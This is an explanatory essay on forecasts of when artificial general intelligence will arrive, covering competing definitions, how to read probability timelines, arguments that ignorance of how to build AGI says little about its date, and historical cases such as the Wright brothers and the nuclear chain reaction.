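# Confident predictions that AGI is far away, and the argument that it could be one idea away

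## What does it mean to be confident that AGI is far away?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a capable human. People who study AI have long disagreed about when it will arrive. Some are confident that it is decades away. Others reply that nobody can know this, because the missing piece could be a single idea that someone has next year. Still others expect AGI within a few years. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia both announced that it was here.

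This disagreement is partly about what people mean by AGI. In Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, lists fourteen mistakes people make about when AGI will arrive. One is forecasting very different things under the same name, so we need to clarify the terms before considering the arguments.

### What counts as AGI

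George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* traces the idea of AGI to a small group of researchers who kept working on thinking machines through the 1990s, a lean period for the field. They distinguished generality from level of ability. For example, a pocket calculator beats every human at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models (LLMs, systems that learn by predicting the next word of a text) wrote clumsily but would attempt almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore holds that AGI arrived with those early language models. Joscha Bach, another pioneer of the subject, thinks today's systems still fall short because a truly intelligent machine should not have to consume the entire internet to learn.

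OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The Chinese technology writer 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, identifies three conditions in this definition: the system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and run largely on its own. It does not have to be conscious or think like a human.

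The choice of bar can decide who is right. In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a commentary by four academics, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that current LLMs already have general intelligence. They began from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and then argued about how strictly to read it. Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, reports that they look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, together with real depth within each. They do not demand perfection or mastery of everything, since no individual human has either. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

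- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few humans achieve.

Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that nobody requires this much of a person before considering them generally intelligent.

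Philosophers who discussed the commentary under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, were mostly unpersuaded. Will Conner objected that general intelligence may require a system to form and pursue its own goals. Chen and colleagues had granted that LLMs do not do this, and compared them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Daniel Story noted that the commentary defines AGI by what humans can do, but then dismisses the demand that AGI should handle physical tasks, calling it human-centred bias. Tim Maudlin raised the old counterexample of a gigantic look-up table, which could in principle give all the right answers but which nobody would call intelligent.

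Maudlin's point matters a good deal to the philosophy of mind but less to forecasts, because most people who worry or hope about when AGI will arrive care about what the system will be able to do, whatever goes on inside it. Conner's point does matter to forecasts, because autonomy is one of the conditions in OpenAI's charter and Chen and colleagues leave it out.

Suppose somebody declared in 2016 that there would be no AGI before 2040. By the standard of Chen and colleagues, that person was wrong by February 2026 at the latest. By the standard of OpenAI's charter, the prediction still looked reasonable seven months later. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the scores of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles ordinary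 office workflows, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks. A system with those scores is excellent at some tasks but does not obviously outperform humans at most paid work. Two people could therefore agree on all these scores and still disagree about whether the 2016 prediction had failed.

The announcements of September 2026 did not clarify what counts as AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, spoke of an AGI era, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. As the AGI Society observes, neither man named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Even a fixed definition would leave open what to count as "the system". On ARC-AGI-3, which places a model in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. At about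 the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the solution, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Whether AGI seems to have arrived depends partly on whether one credits "AI" with all of these results or a single product with some of them.

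### Transformative AI

Some forecasters avoid the problem by asking about effects on the world. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, to explain what the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was worried about. He meant AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. The term deliberately includes AI systems that lack many human abilities but still have that effect. But Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, admitted that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

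Ord uses a more demanding version, which requires systems capable enough to take over the world if they wanted to, and which have at least doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chose this threshold to mark the date by which any work meant to make AI go well must have had its effect.

AGI and transformative AI could arrive many years apart, in either order. A narrow system that lacked common sense might transform the economy before any system qualified as AGI. Or AGI might come first and take a while to have much effect. Ord told Wiblin that even a newly trained superintelligent system might resemble an extraordinarily bright graduate who still had to learn how a particular company works and whom to trust there. He guesses that it could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Someone can therefore consistently believe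 that AGI is already here and that the transformation of the world is 15 years away.

### How to read a timeline

In this field, a "timeline" is a person's probability distribution over the date at which AGI (or transformative AI) arrives, including the possibility that it never does. Three figures describe most of its shape. The median is the year by which the person thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. The most likely year is the single year with the highest probability, and it can be far from the median. The 80% interval runs from the year by which the person gives AGI a 10% chance of having arrived to the year by which they give it a 90% chance.

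In July 2026, Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from about three years to more than a hundred years away. A headline reading "Oxford researcher expects transformative AI in 2038" would be accurate about the median but would omit the wide range of dates he considers plausible.

Two people can have the same median forecast for AGI but very different uncertainty about it. Suppose that at the end of 2026, Anna and Ben both have a median of 2046, 20 years away. Anna's distribution is a bell curve, and her 80% interval runs from 15 to 25 years. Ben is unsure even of the scale of the problem. He thinks the wait could easily be five times shorter or longer than 20 years, so his 80% interval runs from four to 100 years.

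| | Anna (narrow) | Ben (broad) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 2046 | 2046 |
| Most likely single year | 2046 | 2031 |
| 80% interval | 2041 to 2051 | 2030 to 2126 |
| Chance of AGI within 5 years | about 0.006% | about 13% |
| Chance of AGI within 10 years | about 0.5% | about 29% |
| Chance of no AGI within 50 years | practically zero | about 23% |

In a bell curve, the 10% and 90% points lie 1.28 standard deviations from the middle. Anna's lie five years from the middle, so her standard deviation is 5 ÷ 1.28, or about 3.9 years. AGI within five years would be at least 15 years ahead of her median, which is at least 3.8 standard deviations early, and the chance of that is about 1 in 17,000. Ben's bell curve is over the logarithm of the waiting time, which suits a range of "five times shorter or five times longer". His standard deviation is ln 5 ÷ 1.28, or about 1.26. A wait of five years is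 a quarter of his median, which is ln 4 ÷ 1.26, or about 1.1, standard deviations early, so his chance of AGI within five years is about 13%.

Anna and Ben would both truthfully tell a reporter to expect AGI in about 20 years. But Ben's probability of AGI within five years is more than two thousand times Anna's. He also thinks it far more likely than she does that their grandchildren will still be waiting for it. Even his most likely year, 2031, is a poor summary of his view, because he gives it only about a 3.5% chance.

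Anna's view can be called a confident long timeline because she gives AGI almost no chance of arriving within the next decade. Ben has a broad timeline. Anna's median doesn't show her confidence, which lies entirely in how little probability she puts on the early years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, called Anna's attitude "confident long-termism" in 2017, when he argued that not knowing how to build AGI is little evidence about when it will come. The phrase is easily confused with "longtermism", which the philosopher William MacAskill coined the same year for a moral view. The Conversation's *Longtermism* explains that view as the idea that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermism includes no prediction of when AGI will arrive, so a person can be a longtermist without being confident that AGI is far away, or the reverse.

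### Four claims about AGI soon

Arguments about timelines tend to conflate four claims of very different strength. Here, "soon" means within ten years. The percentages below are rough, and their exact values don't matter to the argument.

- AGI is certainly far off. (The chance of AGI soon is close to zero.)
- AGI soon cannot be ruled out. (The chance is big enough to matter, say 5% or more.)
- AGI soon is likely. (The chance is above 50%.)
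- AGI soon is nearly certain. (The chance is close to 100%.)

Ben, at 29%, rejects both the claim that AGI is certainly far off and the claim that it is likely soon. His position is stable, and Ord holds a similar one over a shorter period. Ord told Wiblin that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought it unlikely. He also said that it might well arrive under the current American administration but probably would not. Another of the fourteen mistakes Ord lists is forecasting whether something could happen when the question was whether it will.

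The slide happens in both directions. A person who says that AGI might be one idea away often hears the reply that there is no good evidence it is coming soon, as if they had said it was probable. That may be true, but it doesn't refute the claim that AGI might be one idea away. Similarly, a critic may show that a forecast of AGI by 2028 rests on a careless extrapolation. That is a reason to lower the probability from 90%, perhaps by a lot, but the critic would need a further argument to bring it close to zero.

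"Cannot be ruled out" can also mean only that the probability is above zero. Everybody can agree to that, including Anna, who gives AGI within five years one chance in 17,000. People who use the phrase to argue against confident long timelines need it to mean that the probability is high enough for a sensible person to take into account when making plans, and they have to argue for that claim.

### How "long" became shorter

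The label "long timeline" has itself moved. Helen Toner (2025), in *Rising Tide*, the newsletter she started after leaving OpenAI's board, recalled what the two camps stood for before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. People with short timelines argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years. People with long timelines answered that they saw no evidence of it coming in the next 30 years or so, and that preparing for it was a waste of effort. The burden lay heavily on the first camp. Toner cites an essay from 2016 that took 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. By 2025, she observed, people who counted as having long timelines were often talking about 10 to 20 years, the very range that used to mark someone out as an enthusiast. (She prefers "human-level AI"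 to "AGI", on the grounds that its vagueness is at least obvious.)

Her observation fits people who follow AI closely, but it may not apply much beyond them. One reader replied that two months earlier, somebody had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs. The physicists laughed, and the answer was "not in our lifetimes". This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that some experts in other fields still held the older kind of long timeline in 2025.

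The change also makes it harder to tell who is confident. In 2016, someone with a long timeline was usually ruling out AGI within the next decade. Someone who says "fifteen years" today may have a curve like Anna's or Ben's, and the only way to find out is to ask how likely they think AGI is in the next five years.

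## Why might not knowing how to build AGI say little about when it will arrive?

People who are confident that AGI is decades away often give a simple reason: nobody knows how to build it. Their critics accept the reason but deny that much follows from it. The critics' argument combines points that several authors made separately, and it runs roughly like this:

1. AGI needs at least one idea that nobody has had yet.
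2. Nobody can examine an idea before someone has it, so nobody can tell by looking at it how long it will take to find.
3. Experts who can't see how to build AGI could easily be in that position shortly before it arrives as well as long before.
4. To be confident that AGI is decades away, a person must either know what is missing and how hard it is to get, or have some other evidence that separates a near date from a distant one.
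5. Nobody has either.

Therefore, nobody should be confident that AGI is decades away.

This argument counts against Anna's narrow timeline, which is overconfident, but not against Ben's broad one. It also doesn't make AGI likely to arrive soon. If nobody can tell how hard the missing idea is to find, someone who feels sure that it will be found by 2030 is overconfident too.

The first premise is a concession to people with long timelines, who usually think that something fundamental is missing. If existing methods are enough, they lose their main reason for expecting a long wait. The other premises need more defence.

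### Why nobody can predict an idea in detail

The second premise comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he attacked the belief that social scientists could discover laws of history and use them to predict its course. He argued in the preface that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

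The argument depends mainly on its middle step, that we cannot predict what we will discover. If we could work out today what we will first discover tomorrow, we would already know it. Popper also gave a more formal version, which covers machines as well as people. He argued that no predictor can forecast all its own future results, because it would finish the calculation only after the event.

Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, turned this into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. The first person describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody will invent it in the next ten years. MacIntyre applied the point only to radically new concepts. He also held that people can often explain such a discovery afterwards even though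 nobody could have predicted it, which is partly why past breakthroughs look more foreseeable than they were.

The story works because the speaker has to say how a wheel is made. If he had instead predicted that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy stones within ten years, he would have described the wheel by its use without inventing anything, and his forecast might have been sensible. Forecasts of AGI are like this second prediction. AGI is usually defined by what it can do, so people can predict when it will arrive without knowing how to build it or being able to describe the missing idea.

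People can also sometimes predict how often discoveries will come without knowing what they will be. A patent office can estimate how many patents it will grant next year, even though its staff don't know what most of the inventions are. Popper and MacIntyre therefore rule out predicting when AGI will arrive by inspecting the missing idea and judging its difficulty, but they don't rule out statistical forecasts based on other discoveries. The difficulty with those forecasts is that there are no past cases of AGI to count, unlike patents, where the office has thousands.

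### One idea, but one of the best ever

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, applied Popper's philosophy to AGI in his essay *Creative Blocks* (abridged version published by the Oxford Martin School, 2012). He began by arguing that AGI must be possible. With enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical process to any level of detail. The brain is a physical object, so some program must be able to do what it does.

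Yet Deutsch wrote that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been in the 1950s. He blamed bad philosophy. In his view, people are generally intelligent because they can create new explanations, and they do this the way Popper thought scientists do, by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Nobody understands this process well enough to program it. Deutsch wrote that trying to build AGI by turning experiences and rewards into ideas was like trying to cure infections by balancing the bodily humours.

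Despite all this, he agreed in one respect with the people who expected AGI soon. He found it plausible that only a single idea was missing, though he added that "it will have to be one of the best ideas ever". He reasoned that because humans can create explanations and apes can't, whatever gives humans this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. So it must take fairly little information to turn a mind without the ability into one with it.

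The human genome is about three billion letters long, and only about 35 million single letters differ from the chimpanzee's. A plain list of those differences and their positions would take up about 150 megabytes, or more if it included inserted and deleted stretches. Most of the differences probably have nothing to do with intelligence.

But the list covers only the differences between a chimpanzee and a human, and programmers don't start with a chimpanzee's brain. Suppose that general intelligence has four ingredients and chimpanzees have three of them. The genetic difference would contain only the fourth, and a programmer might still have to supply the three that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. A small amount of information can also be very hard to find. A ten-digit code is short, but someone who tried one code every second could need more than 300 years to find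 it.

The same genetic evidence can also be read differently. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If the important mutations mostly produced more of the same tissue, then the step from ape to human required a bigger brain but no new principle. Deutsch rules this out because he takes human creativity to be different in kind from anything apes have. A reader who doubts that premise could take the small genetic difference as a reason to think that bigger versions of existing AI systems might be enough for AGI.

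Clifford Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which Deutsch called AGI inevitable but very hard, with no sign of its being imminent. That is compatible with AGI being one idea away, since a single idea can take a century to find. He also said in the talk that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. If he is right, the field would look much the same one year before the breakthrough as 100 years before it. We should expect to see no sign of AGI in either case, so the lack of one gives little support to confidence in a distant date.

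Some of Deutsch's followers draw the opposite lesson. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments* uses his ideas to argue that AGI requires a breakthrough in philosophy and therefore "will not sneak up on us". This would follow if the breakthrough had to happen in public, and years before anybody could turn it into a working program. Deutsch's argument doesn't establish either condition, since a programmer might have the philosophical insight and test it the same week.

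Deutsch's more recent statements concern how we would recognise AGI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* recounts his conversation on 24 September 2025 with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman suggested that language models might solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, within a few years. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Altman proposed testing whether a future GPT-8 could solve the problem and explain why it had chosen it and how it had reached the solution. Deutsch accepted that passing this test would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

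Choosing the problem matters to him because he thinks human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations and only secondarily about acting on them. A system that solved a famous problem its developers gave it would show only part of what he is looking for. He also seems to still have doubts about current methods. In July 2026 he led a discussion called "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence" for the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme.

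Deutsch has named something that would convince him that AGI exists, but nothing that would convince him it is five years away. On his view, it is hard to see what could.

### Seeing no path, two years before and fifty years before

Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion without relying on Deutsch's theory of creativity. In a 2017 essay, he replied to people who thought it was too early to work on AI safety and who proposed, in effect, to wait for a clear sign that AGI was close. He argued that no such sign would come to serve as a fire alarm, and that they had no good grounds for thinking AGI was far off.

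Yudkowsky argued that not knowing how to do something feels the same whether the achievement is fifty years off or only two. A person who thinks "I don't see how to do this" will often say that it is fifty years away. His best-known example is Wilbur Wright, who thought powered flight was fifty years away just two years before he and his brother flew. Yudkowsky granted that many people who said "decades" had been right. They were right by luck, because they would have said the same thing much later.

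Suppose you give AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and then learn that the leading experts see no way to build it. Assume they would certainly see no way if AGI were more than ten years away. How far you should lower your 20% then depends on how likely they would be to see no way even if AGI were less than ten years away.

| Chance that experts would see no path if AGI were less than ten years away | Your new probability of AGI within ten years |
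|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 4% | 1% |

In the 50% row, before you hear from the experts, there is a 10% chance (half of 20%) that AGI is near and they see no path to it, and an 80% chance that it is far and they see no path. Once you know that they see none, the chance that it is near is 10 ÷ (10 + 80), or about 11%.

The top row shows the strong version of Yudkowsky's claim, that the experts' ignorance is no evidence at all. That is too strong, because some of them would probably see the path several years ahead. But to go from near 20% to Anna's 1% purely because "nobody knows how to do it", you would have to believe that experts would see the path 96% of the time when AGI was less than ten years away.

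The table would look different for a shorter period. By Yudkowsky's own account, the physicist Enrico Fermi once doubted that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was possible, but he knew how to produce one three months before he did it. If the people at the leading AI companies saw no path to AGI, they could be fairly sure it would not arrive next month. Yudkowsky allowed for this, since he thought confident predictions were rarely possible more than a year or two ahead. His argument is therefore weaker over short periods, but confident predictions that AGI is far away cover decades.

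### Whose knowledge counts

According to the essay, the date of a breakthrough depends on the people who know the most and have the best ideas, even if everyone else has no idea how to achieve it. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers and one of them has found the crucial idea. If you interview 100 at random, there is a 99% chance that you will miss that person. You could then truthfully report that none of the experts you interviewed saw a way forward.

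The gap in knowledge between the best-informed researchers and the average one is a good reason to distrust the impressions of outsiders and average insiders. It has less force when the best-informed researchers see no path to AGI either. They may still be wrong about the date, because not knowing how to build AGI feels the same whether it is near or far, but that argument doesn't depend on the gap.

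Sarah Constantin, who was working on applications of machine learning and expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, objected to this step. She accepted that the real state of the art could be ahead of the published one. But one can say that about any technology, and she thought Yudkowsky was not being probabilistic enough. If nobody has seen any trace of a secret AGI project, we should be somewhat less inclined to believe in one.

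She also had a rough way to check whether secret research was far ahead of published research. When she read new papers from the top machine-learning conferences, about half of her surprises were that something was already possible, and the rest were that something she had assumed was possible wasn't yet. For example, programs were much worse than she expected at picking out objects in a picture when one object partly hid another. If secret research were far ahead, she would not expect such an even split, unless the researchers were unusually cunning about what they released.

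Constantin's principle is correct, and every row of the table except the first is an instance of it. Her check is also reasonable evidence against a laboratory having a large hidden lead. It is much weaker evidence against someone having the missing idea soon, because an idea leaves no trace before anyone has it. She established that the lack of visible progress should lower the probability of AGI soon by some amount, but confident predictions of long timelines are justified only if that amount is large.

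### Better tools

Some researchers argue that AGI is far away because their own work is so hard. They spend months getting a system to do one impressive thing and conclude that the public has no idea how far there is to go. Yudkowsky answered that they were judging the future by the tools of the present. He had asked on Twitter how long it takes before one computer-science graduate can do in a week anything that the whole research community could once barely do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years, which matched his own impression, though he did not know the credentials of the people who replied. He also argued that people at the frontier will always find their work hard, because companies don't pay them to do easy things, so the work will feel about as hard shortly before AGI as long before it.

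This answers the complaint about hard work, but it shows less than it seems to, because the five-year figure describes tasks that somebody had already managed to do. A problem that nobody can solve may need an idea that better software can't supply. Better tools do help indirectly, since researchers who can run an experiment in a day will try more ideas than those who need a month. But the remaining problems might get harder as quickly as the tools improve. It's an empirical question which effect is larger, and someone who expects the growing difficulty to outweigh the better tools needs evidence too.

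### What would justify confidence?

The essay's most general claim is that to know AGI was decades away, we would have to know which pieces of the puzzle were missing and how hard they were to get. Yudkowsky doubted that anybody would have that understanding until the puzzle was nearly finished.

This requirement is too strict, because we can sometimes be confident that something is far off without knowing how to do it. Nobody knows how to keep a crew alive on a journey to the nearest star, or how to build the ship, but we can still be confident that no crew will get there by 2040. The star is more than four light years away, and the journey would take about 75,000 years at the speed of the Voyager 1 space probe. Knowing that one unavoidable step is slow is enough, even when every other step is a mystery. This is why the fourth premise above leaves room for "some other evidence". For instance,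 someone who could show that AGI needs more computing power than anyone will be able to afford before 2050 would be justified in confidently predicting that it won't arrive before then.

Constantin had some ideas about what AI was missing. She saw performance on many tasks rising in step with processing power, and she wondered whether better algorithms had contributed much since the 1980s. AI systems were also very poor at applying what they had learned from one problem to another. She suspected that intelligence required something more like concepts or models of the world than the pattern recognition of neural networks, and that this would take new theoretical breakthroughs. These were substantive reasons to doubt in 2017 that AGI was close. But she couldn't say how long the breakthroughs would take, and she admitted that the dates she gave under pressure were inconsistent with each other.

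She was confident of one claim, that AGI would not arrive in five to ten years using only concepts from papers already published in 2017. This is much narrower than "AGI is decades away", because a new concept could have come in 2018. Even so, it looks less secure now than it did then. By the standard of Chen and colleagues, AGI had arrived by February 2026, and the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, appeared in a paper four months before Yudkowsky's essay. Whether her claim holds depends on how strictly one defines AGI and on which later improvements count as new concepts.

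Yudkowsky suspected that most confident statements about AGI being far away were not based on any model of future progress. He once asked a panel of leading researchers what they were sure AI could not do within two years, and they struggled to answer. He also pointed to a 2017 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One group, asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Another, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, gave a 50% chance within 44 years. The two questions are so similar that the gap is hard to defend.

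The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. The group asked about occupations first gave dates for four particular jobs, then for a job they expected machines to master especially late. They may then have pushed their final date back to keep it consistent with those answers. This still suggests that the dates depended heavily on the questionnaire, which would be surprising if the respondents had settled views.

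One reply to Yudkowsky was that long-range forecasts don't always depend on short-range ones. Climate scientists can predict a warmer decade without knowing whether it will rain next week. They can do this because the physics of the climate is well understood and daily fluctuations average out over the years, whereas the date of a single discovery is not an average. A forecaster could still have a sound long-range model of AI without being able to predict next year's results, but the model would need a basis comparable to climate physics.

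Yudkowsky expected that after each breakthrough people would still not know how many more they needed, and that they would go on disagreeing until AGI was very near. So far they have kept disagreeing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports a November 2026 discussion between the researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about whether AI would become more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. This is only weak support for Yudkowsky, since people disagree about distant events too. The range of the disagreement is more striking, because even Erdil, the more cautious of the two with a median of 2040 for the full automation of work, gives the next two years a higher probability than the 13% that Ben gives the next five.

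## Do major technologies arrive unexpectedly, through a single idea?

To support his argument, Yudkowsky cited Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who each thought a technology was distant or impossible shortly before building it himself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, often tells a third story, about the physicists Ernest Rutherford and Leo Szilard. People use these stories to argue that even the best experts can fail to see a technology coming, and that a single idea can suddenly bring it within reach. The first claim holds up much better than the second.

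### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The best-known version of Wilbur Wright's remark comes from a speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, reproduced in *Great Aviation Quotes*. He said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years. He was telling the story seven years later, at his own expense, at a ceremony in his honour. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives two other versions. In one, Wilbur predicted that people would fly some day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. In the other, which is how Orville remembered it, he said it would take a thousand years. Wilbur was clearly pessimistic in 1901, but he may never have said 50 years.

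The Wright brothers had just finished a disappointing season of glider tests. Their longest glide, 389 feet, beat those of the gliders that the engineer Octave Chanute had flown in 1896, but the wings gave much less lift than they expected from the published tables. They went home to Dayton to work out lift and drag for themselves, and almost gave up. They made their first powered flight on 17 December 1903, two years and four months later.

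The progress in those two years came from several improvements rather than a single idea. George Cayley had sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate source of thrust in 1799, and the Wrights had worked out how to control a glider by twisting its wings in 1899. After the bad summer of 1901, they built a wind tunnel, measured the lift of many small model wings, designed a better glider, and then added an efficient propeller and a light engine. Wilbur is a good example of an expert who misjudged how far away a technology was, but he already had his most important idea when he made that prediction.

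He told his Paris audience that the mistake had put him off predictions for good, but it hadn't. In a letter of 1 January 1908, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he stood by his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. Twelve days later Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. Wilbur could have replied that the French had borrowed from him. He knew more about building aeroplanes than almost anybody alive, but he found it hard to predict how long other people would take.

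### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's chain reaction

Rutherford spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science on 11 September 1933. Two days later, a New Zealand newspaper, the Ashburton Guardian, reported in *Splitting the Atom* (1933) that he had dismissed hopes of releasing the atom's energy as moonshine. In *Nuclear Fission*, the historians Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) give a more careful wording, in which Rutherford dismissed as moonshine the claim that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

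He had good grounds for saying so. Physicists at his laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, and each split released about 17 million electron volts. But by the figures he gave in 1936, only one proton in 100 million hit its target, so with protons accelerated through a million volts, the process used about six million times as much energy as it released. Rutherford also said that slow neutrons, which were remarkably good at transforming atoms, would open up new possibilities if somebody found a way to produce them in quantity using little energy, and something close to this happened.

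Other experts made worse predictions than Rutherford. Einstein publicly called the effort to release atomic energy fruitless in December 1934. Badash and colleagues report that Niels Bohr said in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical use of atomic energy seemed. Fission, which made it possible, was discovered less than three years later. Bohr is a better example for Yudkowsky than Rutherford because Bohr was wrong about the direction of the field.

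Rutherford's speech annoyed Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London. While out walking that autumn, he thought of a chain reaction. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, then eight. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell dates the idea to the morning after the speech, which would mean the problem went from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours.

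The date is uncertain, since Szilard remembered only that it was the autumn of 1933. The word "solved" is a bigger problem, because he didn't know of any element that behaved as he needed. The patent he filed in 1934 relied on beryllium, and he later had hopes for indium, but neither works. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his secret patent, to withdraw it. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, which meant that the uranium atoms had split. When Szilard learned of this in January 1939, he cabled London to disregard his letter.

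The man who had the key idea gave up on it at almost the same moment that somebody else found the missing part. This supports Yudkowsky's view that even the best-informed people can see very little. But the chain reaction needed at least two breakthroughs, five years apart, and the second was a surprising experimental result that nobody could have reached by thought alone. Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it, because they mistook the fragments for new heavy elements. Badash and colleagues explain that no scientist was prepared to believe that an atom could break into large pieces.

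### Fermi's ten percent

Fermi had moved to New York by the time the news of fission arrived. Around 1 February 1939 Szilard asked him to keep research on chain reactions secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi explained that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and that by "remote" he meant 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* on If Anyone Builds It, a companion website to a book Yudkowsky co-wrote. Rabi answered that 10% was not remote. The story comes from recollections that Szilard recorded about 20 years later.

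In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky described Fermi's 10% estimate as 90% confidence that a chain reaction was impossible. The two figures are equivalent, but the second makes the mistake sound worse. If a careful forecaster gives ten things a 10% chance each, about one of them should happen. Fermi also changed his mind within weeks, once experiments showed that splitting uranium released neutrons. He started the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

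| Who doubted it, and when | Where the remark comes from | Working device | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbur Wright, August 1901 | His own speech in 1908 | Powered aeroplane, December 1903 | 2 years 4 months |
| Ernest Rutherford, September 1933 | Newspapers the same week | Nuclear reactor, December 1942 | 9 years 3 months |
| Enrico Fermi, February 1939 | Szilard's recollections, about 1960 | Nuclear reactor, December 1942 | 3 years 10 months |

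All three waits were short compared with "decades" or "never", but each included years of engineering after the main idea was available. Bohr said in April 1939 that a bomb would take the entire efforts of a country, and for that reason he thought it preposterous to expect one. He was roughly right about the effort, but wrong to assume that no country would make that effort.

### Were the cases chosen for their endings?

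People remember Wright's and Rutherford's predictions because they turned out to be wrong. If experts said that 1,000 inventions were decades away and were wrong about 20 of them, they would be right 98% of the time, but their mistakes could still fill a book. To learn how often experts are wrong, we would also need their correct predictions, which hardly anyone collects.

These stories show that leading experts can doubt an invention two or three years before building it, so their doubts don't prove that it is decades away. But we can't tell from the stories whether the chance of an early arrival is 2% or 30%.

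The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected atomic energy only after people had travelled to the moon, but it came more than 25 years before anyone did. Others admitted that they didn't know when it would come. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that atomic energy might come in the near future or after a century, but that it would certainly come. Nobody quotes Vernadsky to embarrass experts, and leaving out forecasts like his makes past experts look more uniformly wrong than they were.

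Fusion power is the obvious counterexample. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington suggested that stars shine by turning hydrogen into helium. Two years later the chemist Francis Aston calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive an ocean liner across the Atlantic and back. Rutherford, Mark Oliphant and Paul Harteck achieved fusion in the laboratory in 1934, but they used far more energy than they got out. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control fusion within two decades. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules out of a fuel pellet after its lasers delivered 2.05, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. Fusion still doesn't supply the public with electricity.

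Like fusion, an AIDS vaccine has taken longer than expected. In April 1984 the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years. More than 40 years later, none is on the market.

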